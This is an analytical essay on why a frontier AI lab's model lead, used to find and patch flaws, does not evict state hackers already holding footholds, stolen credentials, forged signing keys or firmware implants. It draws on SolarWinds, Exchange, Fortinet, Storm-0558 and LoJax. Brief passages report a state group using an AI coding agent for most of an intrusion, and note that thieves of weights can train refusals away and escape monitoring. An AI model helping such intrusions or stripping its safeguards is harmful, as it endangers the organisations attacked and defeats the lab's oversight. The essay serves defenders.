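# Why a Stronger AI Model Does Not by Itself Remove State Hackers Already Inside a Lab

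## Early access, model weights and what it means to be inside a network

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. It can use each new model before anyone else and choose which outsiders get it next. Recent models are very good at finding security flaws in software, so during this period of early access, the lab and its chosen partners can search their own systems with a better tool than an attacker has and fix the flaws they find. The model lead is the gap between the defender's best model and the attacker's.

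The attackers who matter most to a lab are state attackers, meaning hacking groups that work for a government or take direction from one. A model lead helps against a group that has not yet broken in, because the lab's software will have fewer security holes. It is much less clear what a better model can do about a group that broke in two years ago. That group may have kept a stolen password or a hidden program that lets it return, and repairing the hole it first used would not invalidate the password.

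### Why a state would want the weights

The most valuable thing to steal from a lab is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out, in a study of how to protect weights, that training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting staff or the research behind the methods. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Those figures are old and the models have long been surpassed, but a thief still avoids the cost of training.

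Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the lab's safeguards, as Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, discusses in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A lab normally monitors requests to its service and trains the model to refuse some of them. A thief can run the model on private machines, where the lab sees nothing, and train the refusals away. Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives. Nevo said that depends on the thief's purpose. A state in an economic race might still gain years of progress from the theft. The existence of a better model hardly matters to a state, or anyone else, that wants to do something terrible with the stolen one.

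RAND also sorted the protection of weights into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker that a system could probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 stops most professionals who are looking for an easy target, and SL3 stops crime syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state groups. A top cyber power can run more than a hundred of these a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5, and that some of the missing measures might take five years to develop. The experts it interviewed broadly agreed about the low levels but disagreed sharply about the high ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously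 hinder a top-priority state operation.

A good rating on this scale means that an intruder would probably fail to get the weights out, not that the network is free of intruders. RAND tells labs at SL3 and above to assume that attackers have unexpected access and to check frequently for signs of compromise.

### How an intrusion unfolds

Nevo described the SolarWinds campaign to Rodriguez and Harris. It began in 2019 and was probably the work of an espionage group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service.

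Entry comes first. SolarWinds made software that thousands of organisations used, and the hackers planted a backdoor, a hidden way in, in its updates. About 18,000 organisations then installed the backdoor themselves, because it arrived from a supplier they trusted. Other intrusions begin with a tricked employee, a bribe or a password that someone left exposed. Many begin with a flaw in software, and the most prized kind is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Entry is the stage at which finding a new flaw matters most to both sides. If the defender finds it first and fixes it, that way in is gone. (The fix would not have helped the SolarWinds customers, whose own software needed no flaw for the trick to work.)

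The intruder then sets up a way to come back, called a foothold. A foothold has persistence if it can survive restarts, patches and reinstallation. In the SolarWinds case, the backdoor served as both entry and foothold. The hackers chose more than 200 of the 18,000 organisations and installed further malware there, which stayed silent for about two weeks before it contacted its controllers. A new flaw can help an intruder plant a foothold in a well-protected place, but fixing the flaw afterwards does not remove the foothold.

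Next the intruder collects credentials, meaning anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as passwords, session tokens, access keys and signing keys. The SolarWinds hackers took certificates along with emails and documents. Software flaws can also help an intruder at this stage. A serious one that Anthropic's model found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge certificates. A patch stops the forgery, but a genuine credential that has already been stolen still works on a fully updated system.

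Once an intruder has credentials, they move from the first machine towards the ones that hold something valuable, which is called lateral movement. This is the second stage where new flaws matter a good deal, because an intruder with an ordinary user's account often needs a flaw to gain an administrator's powers, unless they have stolen the administrator's password. Using valid accounts and the network's own administrative tools is called living off the land, and it leaves no malware to find.

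The intruders' last step is to copy the data out of the network. Emails are easy to take, but weights are harder because a frontier model takes up terabytes. RAND counted this size as an advantage for the defender, since a lab can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A software flaw matters at this stage mostly if it is in the program that guards the weights.

The SolarWinds hackers were inside for about 14 months before anyone noticed, and human operators directed each of the roughly 200 intrusions by hand. AI can now do much of that work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's own coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. The agent scouted the targets, exploited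 flaws, harvested credentials, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data, but it got into only a few of the organisations. The paper adds that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

In Nevo's summary, zero-days can help an attacker at every stage, from breaking in to staying hidden. That seems right, but an intruder with good credentials can get through most of the later stages without one.

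### The case for the head start

Project Glasswing is the best evidence that early access is worth something. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the aim was to give defenders a "durable advantage" and describes some of the flaws the model had already found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, allowed anyone to crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary account to full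 control of a machine.

Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), said the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

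This case is stronger than the raw counts suggest, partly because the defenders have a deadline and their lead lets them work ahead of it. In June, when about 150 more organisations joined, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If a vendor fixes a flaw in that time and users install the patch, the attackers can't exploit it with later models.

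The partners maintain widely used software, so one repair protects many networks, including the labs' own. Anthropic noted that much of its own infrastructure depends on the open-source projects it scans.

The least discussed argument is that fixing old flaws can also disable weapons a state already has. Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report flaws to the government, which, Nevo said, passes them to its offensive hackers. A state with a stockpile of zero-days loses some of them whenever a defender independently finds the same ones. This has happened at least once. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers knew about, and the fix came before they could use it. A model that is better at finding flaws can therefore shrink an attacker's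 existing stock of unused flaws to some extent, but this does not remove access the attacker already has to a network.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading closed models when British and American government testers compared them in July 2026. On 41 recent flaws in the browser engine V8, Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. On a simulated corporate network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. These results probably overstate the lead over state attackers, who can also use models from other countries, as the group that Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025 did.

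Early access can also lapse. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Some trusted partners received an exemption two weeks later.

### Found is not the same as fixed

By October the totals were much higher. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and 5,500 more from its scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of them were rated high or critical. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey.

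These counts cover verified flaws, which stay open until someone repairs them, as Anthropic has acknowledged from the start. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched 75. This was partly because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before details become public, and partly because maintainers were overloaded. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

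Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the open-source work, covering flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) posted the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared directly with November's.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
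| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a patch doubled, and the number without one tripled. The last row overstates the problem somewhat, because Anthropic sent many of the reports without outside checking and some will be false alarms. The list of candidates is much longer than the list of reports, at 37,966. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a candidate before anyone has examined it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic also notes that even when a patch exists, not everyone has installed it.

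The harshest critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. That is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, but Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. Garrity had already complained about the same mismatch in September, when the figures were 202 and 421. Both counts leave out most of the fixes that partners made to their own products. Mozilla made 271 fixes in a single Firefox release, which is more than the ledger's total and over two fifths of the dashboard's.

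Two other findings in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) are harder to dismiss. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Attackers are also known to have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic by November. This could mean that most of the flaws were never much use to anyone, that the fixes came in time, or that attackers used the flaws quietly, as a state would want to. The figure is a reason not to count every fixed flaw as a prevented break-in, but it doesn't show much more than that.

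### The argument that a lead leaves something out

Suppose all of this goes well, and the patches catch up. There is still an argument that a lab with a state intruder already inside would have less to celebrate than it thinks. It goes like this:

1. A model lead mainly finds and closes software flaws.
2. A foothold that a state gained earlier does not depend on those flaws.
3. States may hold such footholds in labs or in the labs' suppliers.
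4. Eviction, which means removing every foothold so that the intruder would have to break in afresh, is slow and uncertain.
5. So a model lead leaves part of the risk untouched.

The premises do not support the stronger claim, which people sometimes make, that early access helps only against future intrusions. To support it, "mainly" in premise 1 would have to be "only", and premise 2 would have to hold at every stage of an intrusion.

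Premise 2 holds for keeping a foothold but is weaker for using one. Suppose an intruder has had a backdoor on one employee's laptop since 2024. To reach the weights, the intruder still has to get through other machines and permissions, and may well have been counting on a flaw to do it. If the lab fixes that flaw, the backdoor survives but no longer offers a way to the weights. Patching does little to stop an intruder who has an administrator's credentials.

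RAND's list of 38 ways to get at a lab's weights supports the premise. On a plain reading, about seven of them exploit software flaws. The rest include stolen credentials, bribery, physical break-ins and tampering by suppliers, and RAND warns that extra investment against one category does not make up for gaps in another. The count doesn't measure how often attackers use each method, so seven out of 38 is not a share of the danger.

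Premise 3 is only that states *may* hold footholds, which is hard to deny. RAND reports that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The same secrecy would make a clean lab and a compromised one look alike from outside, so we can't use the premise to estimate how likely a foothold is. The standard example for premise 4 is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone companies.

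Premise 1 is the most contestable, because a model that can search a million lines of code for a mistake can presumably also search a million lines of login records for an intruder. Anthropic lists automated threat detection and response among the uses of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's undated page *Defend at the pace threats now demand* describes Claude as running across the lab's own detection, investigation and remediation work. Security firms that monitor clients' networks report that AI has cut the time to investigate an incident from hours to minutes. In one small case from Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account.

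The bank's intruder, however, was doing something conspicuous, while a state that holds a foothold in reserve may do nothing for months. The published evidence on finding flaws includes counts, error rates and a public ledger that a hostile critic can check in detail, but the evidence on hunting intruders inside a lab is mostly statements that the lab does it. Secrecy explains some of this gap, since no company wants to publish how it looks for spies, but a search for intruders is also harder to verify. An engineer can test a reported flaw by running the code to see whether it crashes. There is no comparable test when a model searches the logs and reports no intruder, because the logs of a clean network may look much like those of a network with a careful intruder using valid credentials.

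## Backdoors and stolen credentials that survive a patch

A patch replaces faulty code in a program with corrected code. The vendor sends the same patch to every customer without knowing what else is on each customer's machine. If an intruder has already used the fault to save a file on a machine, the patch will normally leave that file in place.

Removing the intruder is a separate job, and it is harder to know when it is finished. A vendor can test a patch once and ship it to everyone, and a machine's owner can check the version number to confirm it was installed. Removal has no such check, and it starts with working out what the intruder did, which differs from machine to machine.

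Many organisations are behind even on patching, which is the easier job. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that hackers have used in real attacks. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median fix took 43 days.

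### The Exchange servers of 2021

In January and February 2021, hackers used several zero-days in Microsoft Exchange, the email software that many organisations run on their own servers. The hackers read email and left web shells behind. The Record's *FBI operation removed web shells from hacked Exchange servers across the US* attributes the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored groups.

A web shell is a small script stored among a web server's pages. Anyone who knows its address can send it commands over an ordinary web connection, and the server carries them out. The hackers needed the Exchange flaws only to install the script, and patching the flaws did not delete it.

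Microsoft announced the attacks on 2 March and published patches. According to the US Justice Department, other hacking groups then started using the same flaws because they had learned of them from the announcement. Microsoft and other companies released detection tools during March, and the FBI and CISA published joint advice on 10 March. Owners cleaned thousands of machines, but hundreds of American servers still had web shells on them at the end of the month. The remaining shells may have been harder to find than most because each had its own file name and location, so owners could not search for a known name.

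On 13 April the FBI removed the hackers' web shells itself, with a court's permission. It sent a command through each shell instructing the server to delete that shell. The FBI said it did this on as many systems as it could.

The operation was deliberately limited to the web shells of one early group. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for anything else hackers might have installed through the shells. The Justice Department acknowledged these limits and told owners they might still have to expel hackers from their networks.

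The case is weaker evidence that backdoors outlive patches than people often claim. The Justice Department called the servers "vulnerable" and did not say how many had the patch. Some owners had probably neither patched nor cleaned their servers. The case is better evidence of how slow removal can be even when the whole industry knows what to look for and the tools are free. It also shows that removing a backdoor can fall short of evicting the intruders. A group that had used its web shell in February to copy passwords, or to plant a second program elsewhere in the network, would have lost little on 13 April.

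### The file link on Fortinet firewalls

The 2025 Fortinet case shows the difference between patching and removal more clearly, because the intruders could still read files on the devices after the devices were updated.

Fortinet's FortiGate devices sit at the edge of a company's network. They work as firewalls, and many also run a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect from outside. Hackers broke into thousands of them through three flaws, each of which let a stranger run code on the device. Mankowski (2025), writing for Austria's national computer emergency team in *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access*, reported that the hackers then created a symbolic link, a shortcut from one place in a file system to another. They put it in the folder that holds the language files for the VPN's login page, which the device gives to anyone without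 a login. The link led to the rest of the file system, so anyone who knew the right address could read the device's files, including its full configuration.

Fortinet had fixed all three flaws, but the patches did not remove the link. An owner who updated the device would have seen the correct version number and had no particular reason to look further. The link was only a file that pointed somewhere it should not, and no malicious program was running on the device.

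France's computer emergency response team found compromises dating from early 2023. Its Austrian counterpart learned of the problem from a third party in early 2025 and began warning network operators in February. Fortinet told the public on 10 April. An organisation could therefore have installed every patch on time after the break-in and still had an intruder reading its firewall's configuration for about two years.

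The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for compromised machines, first counted more than 14,000 Fortinet devices with the symlink backdoor. SC Media's *Toll of symlink backdoor-compromised Fortinet devices increases* reports that the count rose to 16,620 within days. Austria had up to 840 at the peak.

Hackers with read-only access could not change anything through the link, but they could read the firewall's configuration, which contains secrets that work elsewhere. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) told affected organisations to assume compromise and reset all of these secrets: the VPN credentials, the user accounts, the keys the device shares with other devices, and the credential it uses to look people up in the organisation's staff directory. France's team went further, saying that updating the device and deleting the link were "not sufficient in the event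 of a compromise", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. It said owners should disconnect the device, preserve its data for investigators, and reset every secret stored on it and every login secret that might have passed through it. For a VPN gateway that a hacker may have controlled since 2023, that could mean resetting the password of everyone who had worked from home in the past two years.

The official instructions differed considerably in how much work they required. CISA's *Fortinet Releases Advisory on New Post-Exploitation Technique for Known Vulnerabilities* (2025) advised administrators to upgrade, review the configuration and reset credentials that might have leaked. An administrator in a hurry could do that in an afternoon and skip most of what the French advice called for. The French advice seems to better match what the intruders could have learned.

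Fortinet's April 2025 updates deleted the link and stopped the login page from following such links. Peter Gabaldón, a researcher at the Spanish firm ITRESIT, later found that a slightly altered web address could get round the second protection. Fortinet's *SSL-VPN Symlink Persistence Patch Bypass* (2026), published on 10 February, lists every version of the three older product lines as affected, including the ones that CISA had told people to install in April 2025. The April updates for the two newest lines were already safe, and Fortinet advised customers on the older lines to move to a newer one.

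The gap mattered only on devices where the link was still present or someone had put it back, but such devices did exist. NVD's *CVE-2025-68686 Detail*, an entry in the US government's register of software flaws, records that CISA added the bypass to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 27 July 2026, more than a year after the original fix. Everywan's *Patching is not cleaning*, a post by a company that sells security monitoring, reports that Gabaldón scanned 3,503 devices and found 144 still compromised, or about 4 percent. This is one person's sample and should not be extrapolated to all devices worldwide, but it suggests that the problem continued after the update came out.

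Under a June 2026 directive, US federal agencies that patch a flaw must also, in designated cases, check whether an attacker got in before the patch (CISA, 2026). CISA's reasons included the worry that AI will shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on unpatched machines. The strictest rule applies when the machine is reachable from the internet, an attacker can automate the whole attack, the attack gives control of the system, and there is evidence that someone has already exploited the flaw. Agencies then have three days to fix the flaw and must also investigate whether anyone got in.

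At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, so the burden may be manageable. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects the deadline to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet it.

The condition about evidence is a problem when the attacker is a state, because a state that uses a zero-day sparingly, against a few valuable targets, may leave no public evidence of an attack. If a lab's model then finds the same flaw and the vendor fixes it, the fix will look routine, and the state's victims will have no special reason to check for an intruder. This could become more common as AI finds more flaws. Attackers were presumably already using some of the flaws that Anthropic's partners have reported, and the patches for those flaws should have prompted investigations. But nobody can say which flaws those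 were, and today's staff could not investigate every machine after every patch.

### Passwords and session tokens

A stolen credential is harder to detect than a web shell or a file link, which a defender might find on the machine. The thief's copy is kept elsewhere, so it leaves nothing on the victim's machine, and the original keeps working.

Passwords are the easiest credentials to replace, but people reuse them, and old ones circulate for years. FortiBleed, a campaign that security agencies began warning about in June 2026, has used leaked and reused passwords to attack the same family of Fortinet devices. Greig (2026), in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*, reports that it has affected more than 86,000 devices in 194 countries. The hackers try passwords from earlier Fortinet leaks and from the logs of password-stealing malware. When one works,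 they copy the device's stored passwords, which are scrambled, and use a cluster of graphics chips to guess the originals. The agencies know the procedure in unusual detail because the hackers left one of their servers exposed.

Changing stolen passwords may not be enough to keep hackers out. *FortiBleed is still active, with attackers locking admins out of Fortinet firewalls* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the hackers create new accounts on the device as soon as they get in. Resetting every employee's password does not affect those accounts, because they belong to no employee. In some cases the hackers have also deleted the original accounts, so the owner could not log in to the firewall at all. The FBI and Secret Service warned that recovery might take steps "beyond standard patching and password resets", and they told organisations to check that every account on their devices was legitimate.

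FortiBleed is mainly a criminal business that sells access to ransomware gangs, but state attackers can also use access that criminals have collected. Greig mentions an allegation that Russian hackers used the campaign to get into the email accounts of British government officials.

After someone logs in to a website, the server gives the browser a session token, a long string of characters that the browser sends with every later request so that the user doesn't have to type a password for each page. The server treats anyone who presents the token as that user, so a thief who copies it can get in without a password or a code from a phone, even if the victim's login was very well protected. Tokens expire, which limits the damage, but changing a password does not always cancel the tokens already in use.

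Citrix, which makes remote-access gateways, fixed a flaw in October 2023 that let outsiders read session tokens from a gateway's memory. The security firm Mandiant found that hackers had been exploiting it since late August and that the sessions they stole could keep working after the update, so customers who had patched still had to end every open session. Citrix gave similar instructions in June 2025 when it fixed a similar flaw. Ending the sessions takes minutes and causes little more than annoyance, but an administrator has to know to do it.

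### Keys that programs use

Programs also have to log in to one another. A program that makes backups, for instance, needs permission to read the files. It can't type in a code from a phone as a person would, so it uses an access key, and anyone with a copy can do whatever the program is allowed to do. These keys often last for years. Engineers paste them into scripts, support tickets, chat messages and emails, and after a while nobody is quite sure where all the copies are or what would break if someone cancelled the key.

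A 2025 break-in at the software company Salesloft showed that an intruder with such keys can copy other organisations' data even if those organisations' own systems have no flaw. Salesloft owned Drift, a chat tool that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. A hacker had access to Salesloft's code repository between March and June and eventually obtained the tokens that Drift used for these connections. Google's threat researchers reported that the hacker used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to copy data from Salesforce customers, and that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

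The hacker then searched the stolen records for more credentials, since customers often paste keys into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its own copy of the stolen data and found 104 of its access tokens. It replaced all of them, though it had seen no sign of misuse.

State attackers do this too. In late November 2023, the Russian foreign intelligence group behind the SolarWinds campaign, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that did not require a second proof of identity. The group used the account to reach a forgotten test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate network, and used those rights to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and announced it a week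 later.

On 8 March, after the discovery, Microsoft said that the group was using secrets from the stolen email to get, or try to get, further access, and that it had reached some source code and internal systems. Customers had sent some of those secrets to Microsoft by email, so they were at risk too. In April CISA ordered the affected federal agencies to identify and replace any of their credentials in the stolen messages.

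Microsoft had the same emails as the thieves, so in principle it could have made a complete list of the exposed secrets. In practice it had to read an enormous amount of correspondence, looking for things that might be a password or a key, while the thieves were reading it too. The group needed only one working secret that Microsoft had not yet replaced. (An AI lab has the same weakness if its engineers send keys to each other in chat messages, and it would be surprising if none of them ever did.)

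### Master keys and forged logins

In a large organisation, people log in once to a central identity service, which issues a digital document that gives them access to other systems. When a mail server receives this document, it checks a mathematical seal that only the holder of a certain secret key could have made, without contacting the identity service. If the seal is correct, the server accepts whatever name and permissions the document lists.

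Anyone with a copy of the key can forge a correctly sealed document that names any user, including one with full administrative powers. The forger doesn't need the user's password, so changing it has no effect. Requiring a second proof of identity doesn't help either, because the identity service asks for it at a step the forger skips. The service also has no record of the forgery, because it never issued the document.

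The organisation has to replace the key, and everything that depends on the key has to accept the new one. In Windows networks, the identity service runs on machines called domain controllers, and the key belongs to an account named krbtgt. When someone logs in, a domain controller issues a ticket encrypted with this key. The domain stores the account's current and previous passwords and accepts tickets made with either, to avoid logging everyone out whenever the password changes.

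So an administrator has to reset it twice. After the first reset, the stolen key is the "previous" one, and forged tickets can still work until the second reset removes it. If the second reset comes too soon, the new key may not have reached every domain controller, and legitimate tickets made with the original key will stop working, which can cut off people and programs across the network. Microsoft therefore advises waiting at least ten hours, the normal lifetime of a ticket, between the two. In an emergency, the defender has to choose between giving the intruder those ten hours and risking an interruption to the business. An intruder who still controls a domain controller can also copy the new key.

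The SolarWinds hackers used forged logins of this general kind to move from their victims' own networks into their cloud accounts. Many organisations ran an identity service on their own premises and had set up Microsoft's cloud to trust it. In December 2020 the US National Security Agency and CISA described how hackers with administrative control of such a network could steal the key that signed its logins and then enter the cloud as any user. The security company CyberArk had published the technique three years earlier. It did not rely on a flaw in the cloud service, because the forged logins were signed with the genuine key. A victim that deleted the backdoored SolarWinds update would still have had to replace that key, which is why the official procedure for evicting the group covered the identity service closely.

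Volexity, a security firm, found a smaller version of the same trick at an American think tank that the group had broken into more than once. The think tank's email required a second proof of identity through a service called Duo. The hackers had stolen a secret key from the mail server and used it to forge proof that a user had passed Duo's check, so they needed only the user's password. Duo was working as designed, and changing passwords would not have cancelled the key.

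The Microsoft key used by Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a Chinese espionage group, is a more troubling case because its theft remains unexplained. In May and June 2023, the group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed something odd in its mail logs in mid-June and alerted Microsoft, which traced the access to forged tokens carrying a valid Microsoft signature.

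The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, published its findings in April 2024 as *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The signing key dated from 2016 and was for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them at all in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. The key was therefore still valid in 2023, and Microsoft had no alert for old keys that needed to be retired.

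The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group stole the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had probably slipped into a record of a software crash, which a hacker then took from an engineer's account. By March 2024 it had conceded that it had never found a crash record containing the key. Its investigators had worked through 46 hypotheses, including that a thief was present when the key was created and that an adversary had a quantum computer.

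Microsoft is one of the best-equipped defenders in the world, yet it could not reconstruct the theft of a single known key, even with the full attention of its security staff and the US government. A lab should not assume that it could reconstruct a theft from its own systems. Because the key's theft remains unexplained, the group may also have had another way into Microsoft that the investigation did not find.

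A lead in AI models can sometimes make a stolen credential much less useful, though. The key in this case was for consumer accounts and should never have opened government mailboxes, but it did because of a flaw in how Microsoft's systems checked which kind of account a key was for. If someone had found and fixed that flaw in 2022, the stolen key would have been useless against the State Department, even with Microsoft unaware of the theft. The newest models are good at searching code for this sort of mistake. Fixing it would not have protected the consumer accounts that the key was made for.

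### How a stronger model changes the replacement of secrets

Replacing a credential is more tedious than difficult. Someone has to find every place that uses it, work out what will break, put the new one in and check that everything still runs. Most of that is reading and editing code and configuration files, which current models do well and quickly. A model could also read a stolen mailbox and list every password and key in it, which would have been very useful to Microsoft in January 2024. This is a prediction based on what models can do with code and text, not a measured result, but it seems safe.

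In October 2023, hackers stole customer data from Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and thousands of Cloudflare's credentials were exposed. Cloudflare replaced nearly all of them, but missed one access token and three accounts belonging to programs because its staff mistakenly believed they were unused. In November, a hacker who Cloudflare believed was working for a state used those four credentials to get into its internal documentation and some of its source code. Cloudflare caught the intruder on 23 November. It then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined nearly 4,900 systems, and a large part of its technical staff worked on little else until early January.

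A good model would very probably have noticed that the four credentials were still active, since the login records would show whether anyone was using them. It could also have shortened the weeks of replacement work that followed. Both would help against an intruder who has already stolen something, which counts against the strong claim that early access helps only with future intrusions.

But the attacker can use a model for the same work, and does not need the best one. Picking passwords out of stolen email is easy for a model that is a year or two old. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was doing it with Claude, and the FortiBleed hackers have spent heavily on AI tools. A state that copied a lab's email last year has had plenty of time to search it. A lab with a better model can search faster, but it has no reason to start unless it knows about the theft.

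A lab can replace a stolen credential without knowing about the theft, as long as it knows the credential exists. Companies have avoided replacing credentials often because the work is laborious and breaks things, which is why Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys. If a model makes the job easy and reliable, a lab could replace every credential every few weeks, and a thief with an old copy would lose access even if nobody had discovered the theft. If Microsoft had retired its 2016 key on schedule, Storm-0558 could not have used it in 2023, however the group obtained it.

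A credential that is missing from the lab's list is harder to revoke. It may be a key that an engineer created for a test and forgot, like the application that let Midnight Blizzard into Microsoft's email, or an account that the intruder created under a dull, plausible name. A model can find many of these by comparing the accounts on every system with the people and programs that are supposed to have them, so the list can become more complete than it is today. But the model can search only the systems that the lab gives it access to. The tokens stolen from Drift were held by a supplier, so an inventory of a customer's own machines would not have found those copies.

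Routinely replacing credentials also works only if the new ones go to clean machines. If an intruder still has a backdoor on the server that issues them, the intruder can get each new credential as soon as the lab creates it, and replacing them more often does not help.

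## Tampered firmware and implanted hardware

A lab that wants a clean machine for its new credentials will normally erase a server's disk and reinstall the operating system. This removes web shells, fake accounts and nearly anything else an intruder has saved on the disk. But the main circuit board and most of the cards plugged into it have their own memory chips. The software on those chips, called firmware, runs beneath the operating system, and reinstalling the operating system does not overwrite it.

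### The computers inside a server

An AI server typically has two ordinary processors, eight accelerators (the chips that do a model's arithmetic), about eight network cards, and disks. Nearly all of these parts run their own firmware, often from different suppliers.

| Part | What its firmware does | What an intruder gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Starts the processors and loads the operating system | Code that runs before any security software and can alter the operating system as it loads |
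| Management controller | Lets staff monitor, restart and reinstall the server from elsewhere | Access that does not depend on the operating system |
| Network card | Moves data in and out | A view of the traffic, and often a path into the server's memory |
| Accelerator | Manages the chip that runs the model | A position next to the weights while the model is in use |
| Disk | Finds and returns stored data | A hiding place that survives reformatting |

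The management controller, or BMC (baseboard management controller), is a small, separate computer. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, point out that a BMC keeps running when the server is off and can read the firmware that starts the server. Staff in a large data centre rarely work at the machine itself, so they often reinstall its operating system through the BMC. If an intruder controls the BMC, the lab is relying on a compromised computer to remove the intruder.

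In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that a group it called Equation, which most researchers link to the US National Security Agency (NSA), could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen makers. Reformatting such a drive would not remove the implant, because the drive's firmware handles the reformatting. Nobody has publicly reported a state implant in the firmware of an AI accelerator.

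### LoJax

The clearest public case of a firmware foothold is LoJax, which the security company ESET described in *LoJax* (September 2018). ESET linked it to Fancy Bear, the group the US Justice Department has blamed for the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee.

The hackers imitated LoJack, a legitimate program that helps owners find stolen laptops. Because a thief may replace the disk, laptop makers put part of LoJack in the boot firmware at the factory. The group's tools copied the contents of a computer's boot chip, added a malicious module and wrote the result back. When the computer started, the module could put the group's program back on the Windows disk, even after someone had reinstalled Windows or replaced the disk.

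ESET confirmed only one computer on which the group had installed the firmware module. It thought the hackers used the module only where the chip's protection allowed it and the victim was important. ESET also found the LoJax program on a couple of other machines without any of the group's usual tools, and inferred that it was a backup in case the hackers lost their other ways in. To remove the module, an owner had to rewrite the boot chip or replace the motherboard.

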